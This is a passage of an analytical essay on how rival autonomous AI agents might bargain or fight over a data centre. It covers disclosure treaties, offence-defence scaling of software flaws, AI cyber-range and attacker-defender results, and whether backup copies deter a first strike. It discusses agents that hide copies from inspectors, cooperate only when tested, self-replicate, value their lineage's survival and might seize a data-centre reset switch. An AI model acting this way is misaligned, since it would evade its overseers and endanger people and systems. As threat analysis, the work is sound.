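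Conditional disclosure can help even when no secret is dangerous. The 2022 version describes an auction in which two firms both pay their bids but only the higher bidder wins, much as two agents might both use computing time on weapons. Each firm knows what the prize is worth to it, a number between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its number, and a firm that values the prize at 0.6 bids 0.18 and can expect to gain 0.18. With conditional disclosure, the firm that values the prize more could win it with a tiny bid, and a firm that values it at 0.6 could expect to gain nearly 0.36.

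The theorem's devices recognise only exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that use Oesterheld's method. Each program simulates the other, and discloses and cooperates if the other would. As before, a small probability ε of unconditional cooperation keeps the simulations from running for ever, but a rival can exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the rival can gain at most 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 times the largest possible payoff. For a prize of 1,000 servers and an ε of 1%, that is about 20 servers.

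This loophole is minor if each agent would lose 100 servers in a fight, but if each would lose only 10, the loophole could be as large as the total loss that peace would prevent. Cutting ε to 0.1% reduces the limit to 2 servers but makes the programs slower. The proof that the simulations end relies on the random signal allowing unconditional cooperation at two successive levels, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 1% and about a million when it is 0.1%.

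### When inspection gives away the contest

Conditional disclosure requires A to bind itself before it inspects B's software. If A can't do that, a single flaw can make inspection too dangerous for B to offer. Suppose a strong B, which would win six fights in ten, lets A inspect a copy of its software. If A finds no serious flaw, it learns that its chance of winning is only 40%, and B could get up to 610 servers. But if A finds a flaw that would let it win nine fights in ten, it will accept no fewer than 890, leaving B with at most 110.

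B could have expected 590 servers from a fight. If f is the chance that A finds such a flaw, the inspection is worth at most 610(1 − f) + 110f servers to B, so it is better for B than fighting only if f is below 4%. B can repair the flaws it knows about before the inspection, so the danger comes from those it has missed, and A may be better than B at finding them.

If each agent would lose 100 servers in a fight, B could accept a risk of up to 40%. In general, the highest acceptable risk is the agents' combined losses from a fight divided by how much the flaw would shift the odds. Inspection is less attractive when the agents would lose less by fighting, because an agreement then saves less but a flaw is just as dangerous. If B refuses inspection, A can't tell whether B is hiding a flaw or weakness, so A makes its low offer, and B fights if it is strong.

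A neutral inspector could prevent this. Suppose both agents give copies of themselves to a program on a sealed machine, which works out each agent's odds of winning, reports only those odds and erases everything else. If it reports that A would win four fights in ten, any division that gives A between 390 and 410 servers is better for both than fighting, and A has learned nothing about where to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that B doesn't need conditional disclosure if it can reveal its odds of winning without revealing the flaw.

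They also suggest a way to do without the inspector. The agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but can't act on the outside world. The copies may report only what each agent's device allows. If a copy tries to send out more, the box deletes its contents.

Disclosing only the odds of victory can still reveal private information. If A was confident of victory and learns that its chance is only 40%, it may suspect that B has a hidden weapon and start looking for it. The agents could reduce this problem by first signing a treaty that fixes a division for every possible report of the odds. A would then have to honour the division even if it later found the weapon and protected itself.

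The inspector also has to be accurate. If each agent would lose 100 servers in a fight, a division in the middle of the range can still work despite an error of ten percentage points. If each would lose only 10, an error of more than one point leaves one agent better off fighting. That precision may be impossible if AI capabilities are as hard to measure as Simon Goldstein expects. The sealed machine would also hold both agents' secrets, making it an excellent target, and the agents can rely on it less when software is easier to attack.

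### Hidden copies and slow treaties

A can't rule out other versions of B by inspecting a copy, because B could hand over a peaceful one while running a different version on a machine that A doesn't know about. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that an agent may struggle to show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. A could ask to read the code on B's own machines, but this would cover only the machines that B admits to having and might give A a way to attack them.

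Hidden copies are especially dangerous when a small force can do great damage. A state that hid 1% of its tanks from inspectors would gain little from them in a war, but a single hidden copy of an agent might disable a whole data centre if it knew of the right security flaw.

An inspected copy might also cooperate only because it can tell that it is being tested, and the original might then attack when the decision is real. DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs guard against this by hiding how deep in the simulation each call is.

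Some agents may be unable to read each other's commitments. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand such commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects more generally that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

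A jointly built successor would avoid some of these problems, because both agents could watch its construction and then hand their servers over to it. But the agents may be more vulnerable during construction. Suppose each holds 500 servers and A moves some of its guards to the project, which raises B's chance of winning a fight. If B would lose the equivalent of 100 servers by fighting, whether or not it won, it still prefers the treaty as long as its chance is below 60%. If it would lose the equivalent of only 10, A has to keep that chance below 51%. The agents could both reduce their guards at the same rate, but each would need to verify that the other was doing so.

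Clifton expects this trade-off to be most serious early on, when several AGIs are developing at once and a delay could put one of them at a critical disadvantage. If AI systems can start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or examine each other's inner workings, they may be little better than humans at making deals.

Clifton also suggests that simulations requiring a lot of computation may be the only way to learn how willing very complex agents are to fight. If fighting would waste few resources, only small simulations are worth running to prevent it. For example, if a war would waste 20 servers, an inspection that takes more computing time than those servers could provide would use up more resources than the war.

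### Demands that do not match

Even if the agents solve all these problems, so that each knows the other's strength and can trust its promises, they still have to choose one division from the bargaining range. Binding commitments can make this harder if each agent commits to a different division. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes such problems from problems in dealing with nature. Greater capability should help agents develop a technology they both want, but it won't necessarily settle a dispute with a rival that has also become more capable.

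A wide bargaining range makes small disagreements less likely to lead to a fight. Suppose A thinks it should get 520 servers because it paid for more of the data centre, while B thinks A should get 480 because B has more work to do. If each agent would lose 100 servers by fighting, the range runs from 400 to 600 servers for A, so each would rather accept the other's proposal than fight. If each would lose only 10, the range runs from 490 to 510, and each prefers a fight to the other's proposal. They can still agree on 500, but only if both give up the rule they thought was fair.

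Firm demands are also more tempting when fighting uses up few servers. Suppose each agent commits to either a modest demand of 495 servers or a firm one of 505. Two modest agents split the remaining 10 servers and get 500 each. A firm agent gets 505 from a modest one, while two firm agents fight. If fighting uses up 100 servers per agent, an agent gains by being firm only if it is more than 95% sure that the other will be modest. If fighting uses up 10, it need only be more than 50% sure. Suppose also that each agent is firm just often enough to make the other indifferent between its two options. They then fight one time in 400 when fighting uses up 100 servers per agent, and one time in four when it uses up 10. The average combined waste rises from half a server to five.

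Bargaining experiments give some idea of how firmness works in practice. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games. The statistical agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, even though other players often rejected them. The language models were more conservative. In these games a rejected proposal meant only a missed trade, so firmness carried little risk.

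B could try to avoid a clash by checking what A has committed to before making its own demand. But A can anticipate this and use a program that demands more from any rival that looked first. B could instead use a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, but A's program could demand more from such programs too. DiGiovanni argues in *Taboo “equilibrium”* that an agent may therefore prefer to commit without looking, even though this risks a conflict.

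DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) presents a model that allows for this kind of uncertainty. It has two phases, divided by the time T at which both agents first know which program the other has committed to. After T, the programs report their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They divide the prize if their demands are compatible. If they lock in incompatible demands, each carries out the response it reported, which may be an attack.

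Before T, the agents can commit to parts of their programs, seek or avoid information about each other's commitments, and prepare, for example by developing better ways to commit. A program can be elaborate. For example, A's program might demand all 1,000 servers if it can prove that B's program would accept this, and otherwise insist on at least 500.

An agent may even have a reason to cut off communication. Suppose A can't yet commit to the program it wants to use. B could take advantage of the delay by committing to a high demand, but this helps B only if A hears about it and lowers its own demand. A can discourage B by cutting off communication until it is ready to commit. If B does the same, both risk committing without knowing what the other has done.

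The model assumes that every commitment is credible and that the agents have no private information, so secrecy and broken promises can't cause conflict in it. It does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, in which each agent's program is the best response to the one the other actually chose. DiGiovanni doubts that bargainers would predict each other well enough for that, because each may gain by committing before it learns what the other will do. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide, since it may come from disputes with much lower stakes. The 2023 theorem about conditional disclosure, by contrast, describes only equilibria.

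Agents could also limit the damage when their demands clash. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposes graded punishment instead of all-out conflict. Suppose both agents demand 510 servers. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 490, plus half a server for every server it ends up short of its own demand. Both finish with 470, which is much better than a fight that would leave each with 400, but worse than a less destructive one that would leave each with 490.

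*Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) explores a more ambitious remedy, using programs that can read each other's inner workings. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises the result as showing that sufficiently transparent agents can adopt strategies that guarantee each of them an outcome at least as good as the trade it likes least.

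The value of that guarantee depends on which trades are possible. If they include every division in the range, A's least preferred trade is worth no more to it than a fight, so the guarantee is worth nothing to A. If both agents have already ruled out anything more uneven than 505 to 495, the guarantee is worth 95 servers to each when each would lose 100 by fighting, but only 5 when each would lose 10. Agents that would lose little by fighting may not think 5 servers justify showing a rival their code.

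## Whether digital attack beats digital defence

The four views make different assumptions about how well attacks on software work. "Attack beats defence" can mean that an attack costs less than the defence against it, that it does a lot of damage, or that a single attack can settle the contest. Only the last gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

### Cost, damage and decisiveness

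Suppose agent A can break into any of agent B's 500 servers with almost no effort, but B notices within an hour and restores them from backups. Attack is much easier than defence, yet A gains little by going first because B soon recovers. Now suppose A has a weapon that destroys servers permanently but can reach only 50 of them. B can still fight back with the other 450. A has a decisive first-strike advantage only if one attack would leave B unable to recover or retaliate, however long that attack takes to prepare.

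The earlier condition for a stable division was cA + cB ≥ (pf − ps) + g. Defence that takes more resources raises g and a decisive attack raises pf − ps, so both make peace harder to keep. Greater damage raises cA and cB, which can make peace easier to keep. For example, the two agents that together used 120 servers for guards had no stable division when each would lose 50 servers in a fight, but they would have many if attacks did three times as much damage.

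*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out that writers on conflict between states use "offence-defence balance" in even more ways. Some mean how likely rivals are to attack each other. Others mean relative spending, which is hard to measure because estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of up to a million. Others mean the extent of the damage, which many argue has been small and reversible. Russia's preference for conventional weapons in Ukraine gives that argument some support. The balance can also refer to coercion, because a less advanced country can threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. It can even refer to inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords, which would be part of g for two digital agents.

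The paper concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable. It also predicts that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

### How the balance shifts as both sides search harder

Even without a new weapon, the balance can shift because both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine this effect in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, setting aside first-strike advantage to consider only how much attackers and defenders get for their money. A country that walls off half its border gains little protection, since an invader can go round the wall. If it spends twice as much and closes the gap, it is far more than twice as safe. Germany exploited such a gap in 1940 when it invaded France, which had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Some older definitions instead assumed a fixed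 ratio between the two sides' spending, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, it needs $6 million to overcome $2 million.

Software flaws can work in a similar way. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker and a defender both search the defender's software, which contains N flaws that nobody yet knows about. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds a flaws, the defender finds d, and they search independently, the attacker can expect to have

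a × (N − d)/N

usable flaws. When each side finds the same fraction x of the flaws, this comes to N × x(1 − x).

Suppose an attacker finds each of a program's 100 flaws with probability x, and the defender independently finds and repairs each one with the same probability. The attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is then 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^100.

| Share of the flaws each side finds (x) | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
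|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When the attacker and defender both search very little for flaws, the attacker seldom finds any. As both search more, the attacker finds flaws that the defender has missed. When both searches are almost complete, the defender has repaired nearly every flaw that the attacker could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

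How soon the defender benefits depends on how many flaws the attacker needs. The average number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds more than half of them. But if the attacker needs only one flaw to break in, its chance of success stays at about 95% or more until each side finds 97%. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence if tools let defenders find large majorities of their flaws, faster than new ones appear. Finding 90% is not nearly enough against an attacker that needs only one. Larger programs need an even more thorough search. To hold the attacker's chance to 10% in a program with 10,000 flaws, the defender could miss flaws at a rate of no more than about one in 100,000.

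A search that thorough would protect even an agent less skilled than its rival, though. If its software has 100 flaws and it has a 99.9% chance of finding each one, an attacker that finds all of them still has only about a 10% chance of having one it can use.

Two rival agents are both attackers and defenders. If A and B run the same program and each independently finds half of its 100 flaws, each can expect to know 25 that the other has missed, so both are badly exposed. Whether either gains by striking first depends on whether the attack would stop the other from using its own 25.

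The result also depends on how much the two searches overlap. If B has already found 90% of the flaws that A finds, instead of half, A's usable flaws fall from 25 to 5. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than human searchers do, which would favour defence. Agents built on the same model might search in especially similar ways. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom find the flaws that defenders find, so a defender's search removes few of the flaws that attackers would use. The best later analysis that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported his view, though not conclusively.

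Other weapons may not follow this pattern. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at every missile and each has an even chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through on average, so 2.5 land in an attack of 10 and 25 land in an attack of 100, even though the defender fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could ever fill the sky with interceptors densely enough to reverse this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a related point about AI, arguing that once both sides approach a performance ceiling, a defender can no longer rely on having the better system, so the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack.

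### New code, slow repairs and human error

Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw model assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. The speed of repair matters once these assumptions are relaxed.

Suppose updates to a program introduce one new flaw a week, and the attacker and the defender each take a week on average to find it. At any moment, there is a 39% chance that the attacker knows of a flaw the defender has not found. If both search ten times as fast, the chance falls to 5%, so faster tools help the defender even though new flaws keep arriving. But if the defender needs another week to install each repair, searching ten times as fast only reduces the chance that the attacker knows of an unrepaired flaw from 69% to 63%.

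Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of such a bottleneck in October 2025. According to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*, he feared that AI would reveal flaws faster than organisations could respond. He expected a "painful correction" for those unable to defend themselves with AI, but thought the country would eventually be much better off. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts the same order of events.

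A digital agent might install software patches faster than a company that has to schedule them around its staff and customers. It would still have to check that the patches didn't break anything, and it might have to write its own. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that customers of large technology firms benefit from those firms' security spending, but often run enough of their own software that they need to invest in security too.

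Many attackers get in without exploiting an undiscovered flaw. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that the NCSC's annual report for 2026 attributes 88% of incidents at large organisations to four routes, including phishing (deceiving people with false messages) and the misuse of valid accounts. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected a sharp rise in incidents because attackers can now exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale, not because AI has produced new kinds of attack. Agents with no employees would have fewer people for an attacker to deceive, but they would still have accounts to protect and might depend on human technicians and suppliers.

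*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that attackers have an advantage because exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than building a comprehensive defence. Copies of one agent might coordinate their defence better than a human organisation does, which would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

Defenders can also stop an attacker after it has broken in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast the defender detects an attack compared with how fast the attacker overcomes each defence. Suppose an attacker must get past ten defences in turn and fails if it is detected at any of them. If detection and attack are equally fast, so that each comes first half the time, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, compared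 with about one in 59,000 if detection is twice as fast.

The paper adds that defenders can slow down risky actions, for example by requiring approval or limiting the speed of transfers. Attackers also often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. An AI attacker might therefore gain less from its speed than expected. But these delays help a defender only if a person or program is watching.

### AI attacks on simulated networks

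The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. AISI reported that by May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. On both ranges, the model started with access to the network.

AISI also estimated how quickly models were becoming able to do longer cyber tasks, measuring length by the time a human would need. Its estimates were close to those of METR, a research organisation whose results implied that the length of software tasks models could do had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI limited how much text the models could process because they would otherwise have succeeded too often for it to calculate a reliable trend. It warned against treating any one benchmark as a precise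 measure of capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

These networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that real ones often have. A model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

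AISI then spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a harder simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the simulation had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

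The task was to gain administrative control of the research systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models had to devise experiments and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

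Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, and the network lacked some protections that were incompatible with the simulation. The network ran automatic security software, but neither humans nor AI agents responded to the intrusion.

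The long running times are hard to interpret because no defender was present. If a security team had a 5% chance of noticing the attack in any hour, it would miss 45% of attacks lasting as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, but only 11% of attacks lasting as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run. With a 20% chance per hour, it would miss only 3% of the shorter attacks. But the models had no reason to hide, and might have behaved differently if a security team had been present.

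AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that they did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

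Zero Energy is good evidence that a digital agent can break into an undefended network with few resources. It is much weaker evidence that such an attack can decide a conflict between two such agents. Each run ended when the model gained control, so nobody tried to expel it, restore the systems from backups or strike back.

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra has a similar limitation. In September 2026 the company classified the model's cyber capability as Critical, the highest level in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. The rating describes what the model can do to others, not whether an equally capable defender could stop it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals make it harder for a human to use the model as a weapon, but they are weaker evidence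 about an agent with its own reasons to attack, because it could attack without being asked.

Some targets were still out of reach in a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular. In tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, or "elite", challenges. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for an AI. Even so, an agent that protected its most important systems to the elite standard might have withstood an attacker that could break into most others.

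### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair software flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, teams built systems to do this automatically. For the final, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws. The seven finalists together found 54 of them (77%) and repaired 43, at $152 per fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. In the previous year's semifinal, the teams had found only 37% of the known flaws.

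These rates are well inside the range where the flaw model favours attackers. If a program had 100 flaws, a defender repaired 61% of them, and an attacker independently found 77%, the attacker would have about 30 usable flaws. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and newer models would probably be better at both attack and defence. But if one flaw is enough to break in, the defender would need to repair well over 99% of them to be safe.

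Repairing 100 flaws at $152 each would cost $15,200, about ninety times the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in. This ratio is only illustrative, because the two prices come from different tests, more than a year apart. One repair can also protect everybody who runs the program, so if 1,000 organisations shared the bill, each would pay about $15. Two hostile agents might run the same program but refuse to share repairs, and each would then have to pay the full amount.

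Defensive research can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI for defence may speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in ways that are hard to predict. An agent that published its search tool to help others defend themselves would also give its rivals a tool for attack.

There is less evidence from everyday defence. The British government has begun to explore how frontier models could protect its systems, but *When AI leaves the lab* cautions that a high score on an artificial test may not carry over to real use. The NCSC has also proposed a national "Cyber Shield" in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would respond to attacks as they happened. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asks what will happen to the flaws such a system finds,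 since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone acts on it. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout adds that a mistaken defensive action could be as disruptive as an attack, for example in a hospital. No results from the Cyber Shield yet show whether agents would avoid such mistakes.

### Agents against agents

A few experiments have set AI attackers against AI defenders. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches between two teams. The teams had identical computers with known types of weakness, and each had 15 minutes to defend its own computer while attacking the other team's. Each team used one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to attack and another to defend.

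The 46 defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 25 cases, and the attackers gained access in 13, a statistically significant advantage for defence. But some repairs came too late, missed other flaws or stopped the computer from providing its services. The defenders made a repair and kept every service running in only 11 cases, and they also kept the attacker out in only 7 of those. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 13.

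Balassone and colleagues take this as evidence against claims that AI inherently favours attackers. The evidence is fairly weak, because with so few matches a real advantage for one side could easily go undetected. The defenders also had full access to their own machine, while the attackers received only its address. Most attacks failed, but the model may have been a poor attacker. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and most often neither team captured anything. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes similar 20-minute matches between different models, 40–50% of which ended in ties.

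Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested stronger agents on larger networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker and measured how many targets it captured within an hour, with and without AI defenders. The defenders ran on either the same model or a much smaller one, alias2-mini.

| Defence | Captured on a network of 6 machines | Captured on a network of 30 machines |
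|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling the whole network | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Protecting one machine achieved little because the attacker could go round it. Protecting the whole network stopped the attacker completely, and a single agent could do it for between $1 and $7. On the smaller network, that agent could secure all six machines within about 3 minutes, while an unopposed attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first target, so a defender that started a few minutes late might still have won. These times are small-scale versions of the defence time and attack time in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's race.

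But on the larger network, the defenders succeeded by making every server unreachable. A digital agent that protected a data centre this way would get little useful work from the servers while nobody could reach them. If A's threats forced B to keep its 500 servers offline for a tenth of the time, B would lose the equivalent of 50 servers without any fighting. This loss would count towards g in the condition for a stable division.

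The results were also less one-sided on two more realistic networks. On one, which simulated a military intelligence exercise, the attacker captured all 16 machines with no defender present, but none against an Opus 4.6 defender. On the other, a company network, the same defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of machines captured by 45%. The defenders had administrative passwords, full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start. A surprise attack would remove the head start, and an attacker with months to prepare might know the network just as well.

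A weaker agent may be able to defend a simple network in advance and still fail when it has to respond to an attack. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' first set of contests, the smaller model, alias2-mini, captured nothing as an attacker but kept out Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.6 itself did. It also equalled Opus 4.6 in defending the military network, though much of the protection there came from earlier security measures. On the company network, it noticed the attacker ten times as fast, but then locked itself out of a machine and failed to change stolen passwords. The attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had without opposition.

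Several of the researchers behind both experiments work for Alias Robotics, which makes software for running such agents, so independent tests would be valuable. The matches also used less capable attackers than the two that solved Zero Energy, where no agent was defending. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements in AI to help attackers and defenders equally, since both can use the same models. There is reason to doubt this, because in the flaw model the same improvement on both sides can favour attack at one level of ability and defence at another.

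In both sets of experiments, the agents ran on machines outside the contested systems, so an attacker could capture everything its rival was defending without disabling the rival. In the matches that Balassone and colleagues ran, a team that lost the computer it was defending could keep attacking.

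## Whether a first strike can disarm an agent that has copies

Agent A can disarm agent B by wiping all 500 of B's servers only if B has no usable copy elsewhere. Copies therefore reduce what A can gain by striking first. But they also reduce what both agents lose by fighting, which gives them less reason to avoid it.

The earlier threshold for waiting, 1 − a/c, shows which effect is stronger, where a is what striking first adds to an even chance of winning and c is what each agent loses by fighting. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

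| Situation | a | c | Highest chance of a strike by the rival at which waiting is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 33% |
| Independent copies | 0.05 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Copies that share a flaw | 0.15 | 0.1 | None |

In this example, independent copies make peace safer. They reduce the number of servers lost to fighting from 300 to 100, but they reduce the advantage of striking first by a larger proportion. Copies that share a flaw reduce the losses just as much but leave most of the first-strike advantage. With such copies, A gains by striking even if it is certain that B would never strike, so no level of trust can keep the peace.

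When c is 0.1, copies improve on the 33% threshold only if they reduce a to below about 0.067. Copies that survive and retaliate would also raise the attacker's losses. If retaliation doubled c to 0.2, the threshold for independent copies would rise from 50% to 75%.

### Many copies with one flaw

Suppose a strike destroys each of B's n copies independently with probability 0.9. The chance that at least one survives is then 1 − 0.9^n, which is 10% for one copy, 41% for five and 88% for twenty.

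Suppose a strike gives A an advantage of a = 0.2 if it leaves B with no copies, and no advantage if B still has one that can fight. The average value of a is then 0.2 times the chance that the strike disarms B. If c is 0.1, waiting can be the better choice only if that chance is below a half. When a strike destroys each copy with probability 0.9, this takes seven copies. With eleven, the chance falls below a third, and peace is safer than it was without copies. If the strike destroys each copy with probability 0.99, B needs 69 copies to meet the first threshold and 110 to meet the second. An agent that needs almost no resources to copy a file could easily make that many.

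Independence is harder to achieve. If every copy runs a program with the same flaw, and A has a 90% chance of being able to exploit it everywhere at once, B's chance of survival stays at 10% whether it has five copies or five thousand. A smaller common risk also limits B's chance of survival. Suppose A has a 30% chance of finding an attack that works on every copy, and otherwise has to destroy them one by one. Twenty copies then give B a 61% chance of survival, and no number of copies can raise it above 70%.

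Ordinary computer worms have shown how much damage an attack on a common flaw can do. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of interviews, the host Rob Wiblin recalls outbreaks that disabled enormous numbers of computers for a day or two, until their owners could install a patch. These worms often needed only one or a few flaws, and Wiblin thinks outbreaks became rarer because better security made it harder to assemble the flaws a worm needs. He worries that an AI able to keep finding new flaws could make outbreaks common again.

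Copies of an AI model have more in common than computers that run the same operating system. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying the file that holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) produces a perfect duplicate. Any input that misleads one copy can therefore mislead the others, if they receive it in the same circumstances. The paper explores a different method, in which a model writes the code and training material for its offspring. These offspring can vary, but an agent that trained its backups this way would have to check that they still shared its goals.

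B could instead run the same weights inside different software. If it used five designs, and A had an independent 90% chance of breaking each, B would have a 41% chance of surviving, the same as with five independent copies. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about rival states with advanced AI, suggests that customised systems could become more common because a breakthrough against reused infrastructure works in many places. But B would have to search every design for flaws, which would take more computing time than guarding one.

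Similar but not identical models lie between these cases, because small differences between versions help only if they stop an attack from transferring. Some attacks on one language model also work on others, though how often depends on the models and the attack. Suppose A has an attack that destroys one of B's five versions and has the same, independent probability of destroying each of the other four. If that probability is 50%, there is a 94% chance that at least one version survives. The chance of survival falls to 34% if the probability is 90%, and to 4% if it is 99%.

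Copies that run different software would still not be independent if they all depended on one data centre operator. Wiblin suggests that data centres might need a button to reset all their machines to a known safe state, in case an AI worm infects them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, likes the idea of an emergency switch but warns that the wrong people, or an AI system, might press it. If A gained control of such a switch, it could remove every copy of B in the data centre without finding a flaw in any of them.

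An agent's attachment to its lineage can partly offset the danger of a shared flaw. Let D be how much an agent minds losing every copy, as a share of the prize, and suppose that the loser of a fight does lose them all. An even fight then costs each agent an extra D/2, and striking first is worth more because it also improves the odds of keeping the lineage. The threshold becomes

1 − a(1 + D)/(c + D/2).

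In the bottom row of the table, an agent that minds losing its lineage as much as losing the whole data centre (D = 1) waits unless it thinks the other agent is more than 50% likely to strike. Its own first strike would win only 65% of the time, and failure would end its lineage. If the first striker were certain to win, *a* would be 0.5, and the fear of losing its lineage would no longer deter either agent from striking.

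### From a surviving file to a second strike

A copy on a disconnected disk could survive any attack over a network, but it can't do anything until somebody or something runs it. To have second-strike capacity, B also needs hardware, electricity, a connection to A, and enough time to restart.

The hardware an agent runs on can be hard to replace. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, which takes up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two specialised processors (GPUs) that together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A larger model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, according to *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026). If each parameter took up as much space as in the Qwen model, GLM-5.2 would need at least ten of the same 80-gigabyte GPUs just to hold its parameters.

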